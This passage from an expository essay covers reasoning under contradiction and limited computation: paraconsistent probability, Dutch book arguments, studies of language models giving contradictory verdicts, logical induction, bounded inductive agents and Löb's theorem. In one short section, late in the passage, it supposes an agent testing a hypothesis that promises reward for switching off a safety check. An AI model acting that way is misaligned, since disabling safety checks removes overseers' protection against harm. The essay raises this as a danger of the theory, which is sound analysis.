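The fragmented account describes this traveller better. It predicts a particular mistake, that her taxi will be a day too early for her hotel booking, while the Logic of Paradox doesn't predict which day she will act on. But the fragmented account does less well with a traveller who is looking at both her ticket and an email that gives a different date, and hasn't found out which is right. She knows that her information conflicts and can still reason sensibly about the rest of her trip.

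The two accounts disagree less about logic than this suggests. What they disagree about is whether someone who believes A and believes not A also believes "A and not A". A logic that blocks this step is paraconsistent too. The philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed one in 1970, in which a conclusion follows if it follows from some largest possible consistent group of the premises. The traveller's three beliefs form three such groups:

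- The wedding is on Thursday and she flies the day before, so she flies on Wednesday.
- The wedding is on Thursday and she flies on Tuesday, so she flies two days before it.
- She flies on Tuesday, the day before the wedding, so the wedding is on Wednesday.

The groom's secret career does not follow from any of them. A related approach measures how inconsistent a set of beliefs is by the smallest number of consistent groups it can be divided into. The traveller scores 2, as does the author who believes all 300 claims and also believes that one of them is wrong. Logical inconsistency can therefore come in degrees too, although this measure is coarse.

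The weak point of the fragmented account is deciding where one situation ends and another begins. If every question gets its own row in the table, the table can fit any behaviour and predicts nothing. Elga and Rayo ask for rows fine enough to capture most of what the agent does and coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. This standard is sensible, but people can still disagree about how to apply it in any particular case.

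Arguments about ideal agents can apply to a fragmented agent within each row, where it maximises expected utility, but they can fail across rows. Suppose the traveller's probabilities are coherent both when she books the hotel and when she orders the taxi, but she gives a Wednesday flight a probability of 0.95 on the first occasion and 0.05 on the second. A bettor can profit from the difference, as with a model whose answers depend on the style of the question.

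### Probabilities for contradictions

Standard probability theory gives every contradiction a probability of 0. A theory for agents with conflicting evidence has to change this. Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026), in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, build on a version that Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad developed for Belnap–Dunn logic. It divides a total of 1 among four regions for each statement: belief (evidence only for it), disbelief (evidence only against it), conflict (both) and uncertainty (neither). Then

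- p(A) = belief + conflict
- p(not A) = disbelief + conflict

Adding these gives

p(A) + p(not A) = 1 + conflict − uncertainty

| Rule | Standard probability | Paraconsistent probability |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) lies between 0 and 1 | Holds | Holds |
| If A entails B, then p(A) ≤ p(B) | Holds | Holds for entailment in the new logic |
| p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) | Holds | Holds |
| p(not A) = 1 − p(A) | Holds | Can fail |
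| p(A and not A) | 0 | Equals conflict |
| p(A or not A) | 1 | Equals 1 − uncertainty |

The forecaster who gives rain 0.6 and no rain 0.5 no longer breaks the rules. He might have belief 0.5, disbelief 0.4 and conflict 0.1, or belief 0.3, disbelief 0.2, conflict 0.3 and uncertainty 0.2. The rules now allow any two numbers between 0 and 1 for a statement and its negation.

According to *Two-layered logics for paraconsistent probabilities* (2023), these numbers differ from ordinary probabilities because they measure how certain an agent is, given what its sources report, rather than how likely the event is. An ordinary probability measure over four-valued situations can still always reproduce them, by a theorem cited in *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024).

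This makes it easy to redo the Dutch book argument, because de Finetti's proof needs only a list of possible situations and what each ticket pays in them. Suppose a ticket pays $1 whenever its statement is at least true, even if it is also false:

| Value of "it rains" | Rain | No rain | Rain and no rain | Rain or no rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | $1 | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| False | $0 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
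| Both | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The forecaster pays $1.10 for a rain ticket and a no-rain ticket. This is no longer a sure loss, because he collects $2 if the value is "both". But his other prices have to allow for that possibility. If he still gives "rain and no rain" a probability of 0 and "rain or no rain" a probability of 1, a bettor can sell him the first two tickets for $1.10 and buy tickets on these two claims from him for $1. In every row of the table, the tickets he holds pay as much as the tickets he sold, so he loses 10 cents. If he keeps his other three prices, he can avoid the loss only by giving "rain and no rain" a probability of 0.1.

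Negri (2014), in *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability*, proved a result like de Finetti's for a logic in which statements may lack a truth value. He also found that in this setting, betting on a sentence can differ from betting on the event it describes, although the two are equivalent in standard probability.

If a weather station settles the bets, it will record either rain or no rain, so only "true" and "false" can occur and the original Dutch book applies again. Paraconsistent probabilities can describe the forecaster's conflicting evidence well, but they aren't safe prices for bets on a consistent world. Borja Macías and colleagues add an operator that marks information as reliable and restores the classical rules for that information. For example, a mathematician may have no idea whether a conjecture is true, but be certain that it isn't both true and false.

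The new theory also rules out some kinds of incoherence. In the stock example from the previous section, the probabilities of the two narrow ranges added up to about 0.033 less than the probability of the wide range they make up. To satisfy the rule for "or", the probability of a return in both narrow ranges would have to be about −0.033, but neither theory allows negative probabilities.

### Contradictory answers from language models

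*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara et al., 2026) tested whether models would both verify and refute the same claim. It used 800 questions with proposed answers, half from GPQA (difficult science questions) and half from SimpleQA (short factual questions). Half of the proposed answers were correct. One prompt asked the model whether it could verify the answer, and a separate prompt asked whether it could refute it. The six models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well behind the best.

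The models both verified and refuted about 30% of the answers. They did neither for 11% to 20%, depending on the question set and the size of the model. Their clear verdicts were more reliable than the verdicts they gave when asked in a single prompt whether the answer was true or false. The score, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally, rose by about 0.06. But clear verdicts covered only 54% of the questions, while the single prompt covered all of them, so part of the gain probably comes from skipping hard cases.

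A model with consistent beliefs should rarely refute an answer it also verifies. In the pooled figures, the smaller models show almost no sign of this. On the science questions, they verified 49% of the answers and refuted 61%. If the two verdicts were independent, both would occur for 30% of the answers, and both occurred for 29.9%. The larger models contradicted themselves only slightly less often than chance would predict, on 30% of the answers instead of 35%. However, pooling models that respond differently can hide a connection between the verdicts within each model. The clear verdicts were also more reliable, which wouldn't have happened if the models had answered at random.

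On the factual questions, with one type of prompt, OpenAI's models both verified and refuted 59% of the answers and almost always did at least one. Anthropic's Claude models did both for 20% and neither for 30%. Allen and colleagues conclude that a model that verifies and refutes the same answer has contradictory knowledge. But all the models faced the same questions, so a gap this large may reflect how readily each family does what the prompt suggests as much as it reflects contradictory knowledge. A model that looks for supporting evidence when asked to verify, and for opposing evidence when asked to refute, will often find both.

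The wording of questions can also produce apparent contradictions. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?" But in ordinary English, the negative question can suggest that an albatross *is* an organism, in which case agreeing with both is correct. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that negation in its questions can encourage a model to agree with the questioner, so it uses pairs such as "Is it true that ...?" and "Is it false that ...?"

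Another way to study the link between what models assert and what they believe comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" isn't a contradiction, since it often rains without the speaker knowing. But nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing that it is. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on such sentences, built from 200 statements, in *Assertion and Belief*. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models from three families, each with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. For comparison, each statement also appeared with a harmless ending ("but that's okay") and a contradictory one ("but it isn't").

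When asked whether a speaker called Robin made sense, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often. People rank them the same way. Among the models, only Haiku with reasoning gave a different order. The models accepted Moore's sentences more often when the situation changed, but not when the sentences were reworded. When Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. The same change raised acceptance of the harmless sentences by only 6 and 15 points.

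Zheng and colleagues then compared what a model would say as a speaker with what it inferred as a listener. Suppose Robin's evidence shows that the gate is closed, but she believes that it's open. As speakers in her position, the models would say only that the gate isn't closed. As listeners, they inferred that someone in her position might utter Moore's sentence. Reasoning made such mismatches more frequent. In their written reasoning, the models often recalled a rule about the paradox instead of working out what Robin believed, and Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. Their knowledge of what a speaker may say therefore seems to depend on whether they are speaking or listening, much as Jack's knowledge of his neighbour depends on the question.

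Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes internally while processing a sentence. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how models represent different kinds of falsehoods, from chilling a drink with snow (improbable) to chilling it with fire (impossible) or with yesterday (inconceivable). For pairs of sentences that differed in one such respect, they measured the difference in the model's internal state at the final full stop, then averaged over many pairs. The average is a direction in the model's internal space that separates, for example, sentences about probable events from sentences about impossible ones.

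They then used these directions to classify new pairs from other datasets. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did as well as the probability the model gave to the sentence, and sometimes far better. Sentence probability is a poor guide when an absurd sentence contains words that usually occur together, such as "The scientific research was funded by the microscope". A model can therefore contain information about what is possible even if its word probabilities don't reliably reflect it.

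*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) addresses contradiction more directly, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal state to tell true statements from false ones. If a model represents "A" and "not A" as having opposite truth values, a probe should still work when the statements contain a negation. With Mistral 7B, the probes carried over to negated statements on four topics but barely on a fifth, so the model seems to represent negation on some subjects but not others. Probes also tended to work better on more capable models.

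### Contradictory beliefs or contradictory outputs?

Nobody observes beliefs directly in people either. In a post on Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*

One philosopher explains that "credence" is a theoretical term. We observe, for example, a customer who miscounts his change and complains that it is wrong. We attribute beliefs to people because doing so explains what they say and do.

By this standard, a language model can have beliefs. Elga and Rayo mean their access tables to describe what information an agent can use, whatever mechanism provides it, and suggest that the tables would work even for alien species with very different minds. The question is then whether attributing contradictory beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do next.

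The double verdicts in fact-checking don't yet pass this test. We could give each model a table with one row for verifying and one for refuting, but these rows would only restate the results. The table would be more convincing if a model that verified a claim also relied on it when writing a report, and a model that refuted the claim in another setting also treated it as false there. Allen and colleagues didn't test this. A simpler explanation for many of the double verdicts is that the model tends to agree with the prompt, which would also produce similar answers about claims it knows nothing about.

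Asking for reasons is one way to separate the two explanations. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) has a model explain a claim twice, once assuming that it is true and once assuming that it is false. Given "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model that has learned the right answer may reply both times that the capital is Canberra. If the model is merely going along with the prompt, it would probably justify whichever assumption it was given.

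The mismatch between speaker and listener in the Moore study is a better candidate for a fragmented state of mind, because it follows a recognisable difference in the model's role. But it concerns what people may say, not facts such as whether a gate is closed. For now, "contradictory outputs" is the safer description of most of the evidence, and the probe results suggest that some of these outputs come from models whose internal states distinguish truth from falsehood quite well.

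### Reasoning with a source that contradicts itself

A system that relies on a model's answers has to cope with contradictions whether or not they express beliefs. Allen and colleagues built a reasoner for this purpose, following Belnap's idea of a computer with unreliable sources. It works in four steps:

1. A user enters facts and general rules, such as "Valium is a benzodiazepine" and "benzodiazepines are sedatives".
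2. The reasoner applies the rules to the facts and derives new statements, such as "Valium is a sedative".
3. For each new statement, it asks a language model three times whether it can verify the statement and three times whether it can refute it, and takes the majority verdict on each question.
4. It stores the pair of verdicts as one of the four Belnap–Dunn values and continues reasoning, using a related paraconsistent logic.

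Storing the verdicts matters because the model might answer differently next time, and a proof can't rely on a statement whose value changes halfway through. Allen and colleagues prove that the logic remains sound and complete when a model supplies the values: its rules prove all the valid conclusions and no others. This result holds because valid conclusions don't depend on which values the basic statements have. It doesn't guarantee that the model's verdicts are true.

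One test of the reasoner covered medication safety, with 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs. Some of the rules were deliberately false, such as "benzodiazepines are non-addictive". The reasoner derived 712 further statements, and GPT-4o's verdicts conflicted with the knowledge base in 92 cases. These included all 25 opioids that the rules implied were non-addictive and 11 beta-blockers that they implied were safe for people with asthma. In a classical system, any one of these conflicts would have implied every statement, but this reasoner kept them from spreading and could still conclude that ibuprofen relieves pain.

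Allen and colleagues describe conflicts between the false rules and the model, not within the model. GPT-4o could refute "Valium is non-addictive" and couldn't verify it, which is consistent. The test therefore shows that the reasoner can contain contradictions between its sources, but it is weaker evidence of how the reasoner would handle a model that both verified and refuted 30% of the statements it checked.

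The run took under 13 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the model, so containing contradictions takes little computing time. The reasoner can mark Valium's safety as disputed, but it doesn't settle which side is right, and a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know that.

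## Reasoners who cannot work out every consequence

A reasoner whose beliefs never contradict each other can still fall short of the ideal, because it hasn't worked out everything that follows from them. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) offer an agent a choice between a sure payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. They knew of no way to guess this digit better than chance in fewer than about 10^100 steps, far more than any computer could take. The sure 0.6 seems to be the sensible choice, since the digit is as good as a coin toss and so worth about 0.5. But standard decision theory's only recommendation is to calculate the digit and take the better option.

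Standard probability theory doesn't allow the agent to assign a probability of 0.5 to the digit being 1. If the digit is 1, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the agent must be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is 0, "the digit is 1" contradicts the axioms and must have probability 0. The only coherent probabilities are therefore 0 and 1, and the agent can't tell which is right. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against such an agent just by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't.

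A faster computer would only move the problem to a later digit. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it follows from the axioms. So no agent that runs on a computer, however large, can be logically omniscient.

It is hard to define a good answer for a reasoner who cannot work out every consequence. MacFie (2017) observes in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* that the best answer to a single mathematical question is the true one, and a program can have it built in. If the answer is a binary digit, for example, either "print 0" or "print 1" gets it right immediately, without any reasoning. A theory of uncertainty about mathematics therefore has to judge a method by how it does on a whole class of questions.

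### Prices on sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues judge a reasoner by whether efficient algorithms can keep making money from it. They treat its probabilities as prices, so that a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day has four steps:

1. A theorem prover extends its list of proven sentences. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
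2. Each trader writes a rule for how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell at any given prices. A trader is an algorithm, and it is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
3. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and the rules turn these prices into trades.
4. We value each trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits the list so far.

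A trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 on the first nine shares. From then on every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor therefore can't leave the price at 50 cents. Traders also don't need to know which sentences are true. If "A" is cheaper than "not not A", a trader can buy the first and sell the second without knowing what A means.

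Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into one trader, with less weight on those later in the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The combined trader's total gains therefore stay below $1. No single trader can gain without limit either. If one could, the combined trader would too, because each trader has a fixed share in it and the budgets cap the others' losses.

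Suitable prices always exist because the rules must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can change an order only slightly. A trader that buys a share at a low price and sells it at a high one must then do neither at some price in between. The same argument covers sentences about the prices themselves. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory by the same researchers, gives the example of a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "at 10am tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%". The claim is false if you are confident in it and true if you doubt it. A logical inductor's prices for a series of such claims approach 80 cents.

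### What holds in the limit

The price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The prices settle at coherent values, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0. If A and B can't both be true, but "A or B" stayed 3 cents cheaper than A and B bought separately, a trader could collect those 3 cents again and again. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute end up strictly between $0 and $1.

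A much simpler method can also get every theorem right in the end, by giving each sentence probability 0 until a proof turns up. Logical inductors are more interesting because they can learn patterns long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n would take until long after day n. Its probabilities for the three outputs also come to total about 1, even while it cannot predict which output is right.

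Similarly, if no efficient method can predict certain very distant decimal digits of π, a logical inductor's price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for later and later digits. The price moves to $0 or $1 only once the inductor can work out the digit. A logical inductor also comes to trust its own future prices. Roughly, if it learned that it would later consider a claim at least 90% likely, it would now consider the claim at least about 90% likely. Löb's theorem rules out a similar kind of trust for reasoners that rely only on proofs.

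### What no single day guarantees

The logical induction criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are set to $0. On that day anyone could get a share in "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing, which is an arbitrage profit of $1, the highest possible. But each trader can gain only a finite amount in one day, so this doesn't count as exploitation. The same would be true if all the prices were set to $0 on each of the first million days.

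We can't calculate how long to wait for good prices, either. Suppose a program could name, for each provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above 99 cents, another for 99.9 cents, and so on. We could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether its price is ever too low after one of the named days. The search would eventually find a proof if there is one, and otherwise the check would eventually find a price that is too low, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. This test would decide provability for every sentence, which no program can do.

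The construction does limit how much each trader can gain, but the limits are enormous. The combined trader gains less than $1, and the other traders' budgets cap their weighted losses at $2, so any one trader's weighted gain is less than $3. The trader in place k on the list with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^−(k+b), so it gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the 50th trader, with a budget of $1, the limit is almost $7 quadrillion.

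The theory is still useful for judging the money-pump and Dutch book arguments. It shows that a reasoner can be ignorant of most of mathematics, and incoherent throughout its existence, without any efficient bettor profiting from it forever. An argument that advanced AI will be coherent because it will avoid endless exploitation therefore supports only coherence in the limit, and gives no estimate of how coherent an AI will be next year.

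Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" and don't offer it as a practical tool. They suggest testing whether a version with a limited subject and very fast traders would learn logical patterns well.

### Agents that test promises

A logical inductor doesn't make decisions, not even about which questions to think about next. An agent that tried to maximise expected utility using the inductor's prices as probabilities would have to compare its options by estimating what would happen if it took actions that it will not in fact take. If the agent is a deterministic program, the assumption that it takes such an action contradicts a provable fact. The price of that assumption goes to zero, and estimates based on it are not guaranteed to be reasonable.

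Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice that an omniscient deterministic agent cannot get right. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows it will take the 0.5, the other option is worth 1, so it should switch. If it knows it will take the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should switch back. No deterministic agent can both know what it will do here and choose the option it knows to be best.

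Their alternative, the bounded rational inductive agent, learns only from rewards it actually receives. It faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, which are algorithms that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
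- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it infinitely often by following its recommendation, and the total shortfall between promise and reward in these tests grows without limit.

In the example, one hypothesis recommends the sure 0.5 and predicts a reward of 0.5. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can't keep estimating less than 0.5. The agent's rewards must also match its estimates, and the other option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must learn to take the sure 0.5 nearly always.

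Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses before every decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so even one with little wealth can eventually afford another test.

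Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a new, distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the guaranteed reward and promises 0.6, while the other recommends the digit and promises 0.9. Both start with a wealth of 1 and receive an allowance of 0.1/t after round t.

| Round | Bid for the sure option | Bid for the digit | Agent takes | Reward | Digit hypothesis's wealth afterwards |
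|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.900 | Digit | 1 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.900 | Digit | 0 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.350 | Sure option | 0.6 | 0.383 |
| 32 | 0.600 | 0.603 | Digit | 0 | 0.003 |

Between rounds 3 and 32 the agent always takes the sure option, while the allowance slowly restores the other hypothesis's wealth. After the failure in round 32, the next test comes at about round 12,700. More tests would come sooner after a lucky digit, but the hypothesis pays at least 0.6 each time for a reward that averages 0.5, so it can't keep its wealth. If the sure option paid only 0.4, a hypothesis that recommended the digit and promised 0.49 would deliver that much on average, and the agent would learn to follow it.

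This agent needs more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis, violating the second condition.

### Two such agents in a game

When two of these agents play against each other, many outcomes are possible. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 0.3 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, some pair of these agents ends up arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, each agent gets at least its guaranteed amount in the long run.

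Both agents can therefore cooperate in nearly every round, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. If both expect a reward of 0.5, they have to test the hypothesis "defect and get 1", because it predicts a higher reward. In the proof, they test it only in occasional rounds when the other player defects too. Defecting then earns 0.3 instead of the predicted 1, so each agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis.

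But the theorem doesn't predict cooperation, because it also allows outcomes arbitrarily close to constant defection. A little cooperation is enough to lift both players above 0.3. The proof also uses agents whose tests are coordinated, and separately built agents might never coordinate theirs this way. Programs that cooperate because they can prove things about each other's code need a different argument.

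### Making good use of limited computation

Researchers in an older tradition judge an agent by how well it uses the computation it has, rather than by its coherence. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) traces this tradition to Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that we should judge decisions in light of the environment and the decision-maker's limited cognitive resources.

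Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, made the idea precise for computers. They describe a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long, so it is rational only in a sense that is useless to anyone playing chess. They instead propose bounded optimality, which an agent achieves if its program does as well as possible given its computational resources, even if some of its individual moves are poor.

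Resource-rational analysis, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, applies a similar standard to human thinking. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives their formula, which in simplified form scores a way of thinking h as

score(h) = E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and resources used]

The best procedure h is the one with the highest score among those the brain can carry out. Suppose an agent has to choose between a sure payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to a particular binary digit of π. It can calculate the digit first, but doing so reduces its payoff by c. Without calculating, it takes the 0.6. If it calculates, it has an even chance of finding a 1 and taking the digit, and otherwise it takes the 0.6. Its expected payoff is then 0.8 − c, so calculating is worthwhile only if c is below 0.2. The agent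 reaches this sensible conclusion by giving the digit a probability of 1/2 of being 1, which standard probability theory forbids because the digit's value is a mathematical fact and its probability must be 0 or 1.

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes thinking as a series of small computations, each of which is a mental action, so deciding when to stop thinking is a sequential decision problem.

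By this standard, an agent should often leave small inconsistencies alone. As with the rain forecaster, the guaranteed gain in accuracy from fixing a violation shrinks with the square of the violation's size, but finding a small violation may take as much computation as finding a large one. A program that makes the best use of its computation may therefore fix the large violations and ignore the rest. More computing power would make such checks faster, but it would also let the program hold more beliefs to check.

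Bounded optimality requires someone to find the best program. Oesterheld and colleagues object that this moves the problem from the agent to its designer, who may find it just as hard. MacFie openly makes a similar idealisation, assuming that whoever analyses the limited reasoner has no such limits, because modelling the analyst's uncertainty too would lead to a regress.

Alignment research has so far used resource rationality partly to model people. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), recent proposals use it because AI systems must be aligned with humans, whose cognitive abilities are limited and whose preferences may not even be rational.

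### What carries over to a trained network

A language model's answers depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually keep these fixed while people use the model. This has different implications for each theory.

| Theory | What it assumes | A typical language model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Prices improve forever, with more computing time each day | The weights stay the same, and each new conversation starts from them |
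| Bounded inductive agents | The agent learns from every reward and never stops testing | Learning from rewards mostly stops when training ends |
| Bounded optimality | The program is the best one for its machine and environment | Training found a good program, with no guarantee that it is the best |

Logical induction is the furthest from this. A model can improve its answers by reasoning for longer within a conversation, and Filbry and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made models much better at updating their probabilities. But a conversation ends after finitely many steps, and the theory allows reasoning to be arbitrarily bad over any finite stretch. Even if a model kept learning in use, the theory would guarantee nothing about it unless its learning method met the logical induction criterion.

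The theory of bounded inductive agents is a better match for training by reward, since such agents and the training process both favour whatever has earned high rewards. However, training doesn't test every efficient strategy repeatedly. A model may never try a strategy that would have worked well, and then training can't reinforce it.

Building an agent that fully satisfied this theory might also be dangerous. It would have to keep testing hypotheses with bad records, such as one that promised a high reward for switching off a safety check. The tests become rare enough that their effect on the average reward vanishes. But the theory assumes that there is always another round, so the average doesn't account for a harm large enough to end the series of decisions.

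Bounded optimality fits a fixed network best, because it depends on how well a finished program performs and doesn't require the program to improve. But a network may not meet this standard, and whether it does depends on the environment. A program that is optimal for its training tasks may waste computation or make serious mistakes on different ones. If training does push models towards bounded optimality, we should expect them to lose the inconsistencies that most harm their performance on the training tasks and to keep many of the others.

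## Whether a reasoner can trust its own proofs

A logical inductor comes to trust its own later prices. An agent that acts only on proofs has much more difficulty trusting its later reasoning. Suppose a program controls a valve in a chemical plant and may open it only after proving, in a formal system T, that opening it is safe. The program designs a faster successor that will follow the same rule and use the same system. Before switching the successor on, the program has to prove that the successor will open the valve only if that is safe.

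The proof seems to need just two premises:

- If the successor opens the valve, then T proves that opening it is safe.
- If T proves that opening the valve is safe, then it is safe.

The successor's code guarantees the first premise. The second premise, here called the trust principle, is harder to establish, even though the program already acts on whatever T proves. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the trust principle for a claim only if T can also prove the claim itself. The program would therefore have to prove that opening the valve is safe before it could approve a successor that might open it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, now known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

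The obstacle also affects ordinary delegation. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to find proofs for it. The machine can't act on the assistant's report that it has proved a claim. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows that every line will be correct.

### Löb's proof, step by step

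Write □A for "T proves A". T can express such statements if it includes enough arithmetic, because Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers. Three conditions then hold:

- **Necessitation:** if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **Distribution:** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **Introspection:** T proves □A → □□A.

Gödel's coding also allows self-reference. For any claim A, there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → A). If A is "opening the valve is safe", then L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, opening the valve is safe".

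Löb's theorem is that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. The proof below follows a 2021 essay in Inference by Graham Priest, who devised the Logic of Paradox. T proves every line.

| Line | Statement | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → A | The trust principle for A, which we assume |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → A) | Self-reference |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → A)) | Necessitation, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → A) | Distribution and modus ponens |
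| 5 | □L → (□□L → □A) | Distribution again, chained with line 4 |
| 6 | □□L → (□L → □A) | Swapping the order of the two conditions in line 5 |
| 7 | □L → (□L → □A) | Introspection, chained with line 6 |
| 8 | □L → □A | Contraction: a condition stated twice counts once |
| 9 | □L → A | Chaining lines 8 and 1 |
| 10 | L | Modus ponens, from lines 2 and 9 |
| 11 | □L | Necessitation, applied to line 10 |
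| 12 | A | Modus ponens, from lines 9 and 11 |

By line 9, T has proved that if L is provable, opening the valve is safe. That is the content of L, so T has proved L. L is therefore provable, so opening the valve is safe.

The proof uses no facts about valves, so it also works for "emptying the tank into the river is safe". If T could prove the trust principle for every action, it would prove that every action is safe. If A is 0 = 1, the trust principle for A amounts to the claim that T is consistent. So a system that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

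The proof of Löb's theorem doesn't assume that T is consistent. If T is inconsistent and uses classical logic, it proves every sentence, so the theorem holds trivially. An agent therefore can't avoid Löb's theorem just by having contradictory beliefs.

### Curry's paradox

Let C be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Julius Caesar was a frog". A sentence is presumably true if and only if things are as it describes. For C, this means True(C) ↔ (True(C) → frog), where "frog" is short for "Caesar was a frog".

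1. True(C) → (True(C) → frog), which is one direction of that equivalence.
2. True(C) → frog, by contraction.
3. True(C), by modus ponens, from line 2 and the other direction of the equivalence.
4. Caesar was a frog, by modus ponens, from lines 2 and 3.

This is Curry's paradox, and it has nearly the same structure as Löb's proof, with truth in place of provability. Logicians have usually accepted Löb's proof and rejected Curry's, on the grounds that the principle about truth doesn't hold for sentences like C.

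Priest thinks the two arguments should be treated the same way. If T's axioms are true, everything it proves is true, so the trust principle is true for every claim. We would expect a good axiom system for arithmetic to prove these truths. Löb's proof would then have to fail somewhere, and Priest argues that the only rules that could plausibly be at fault are contraction and modus ponens. In a reply, also in Inference, the philosopher Zach Weber agrees that the arguments are parallel but disagrees about how to respond.

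Neither argument uses explosion, the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. *The paradoxicality of Curry* (Scha, 2025) points out that Curry's paradox depends on implication, not negation, so it can persist in a paraconsistent logic. An agent that tolerates contradictions therefore also needs a weaker "if" to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

### What a weaker "if" costs

Giving up contraction means keeping track of how many times an argument uses each premise. This makes sense for money. If putting one dollar in a machine means that a second dollar will get you a coffee, it doesn't follow that one dollar will get you a coffee. It makes less sense for facts, which aren't used up when an argument relies on them. Priest notes that few people have studied arithmetic without contraction, and he suspects that many standard results would no longer be provable. Weber agrees that the challenges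 may be insurmountable.

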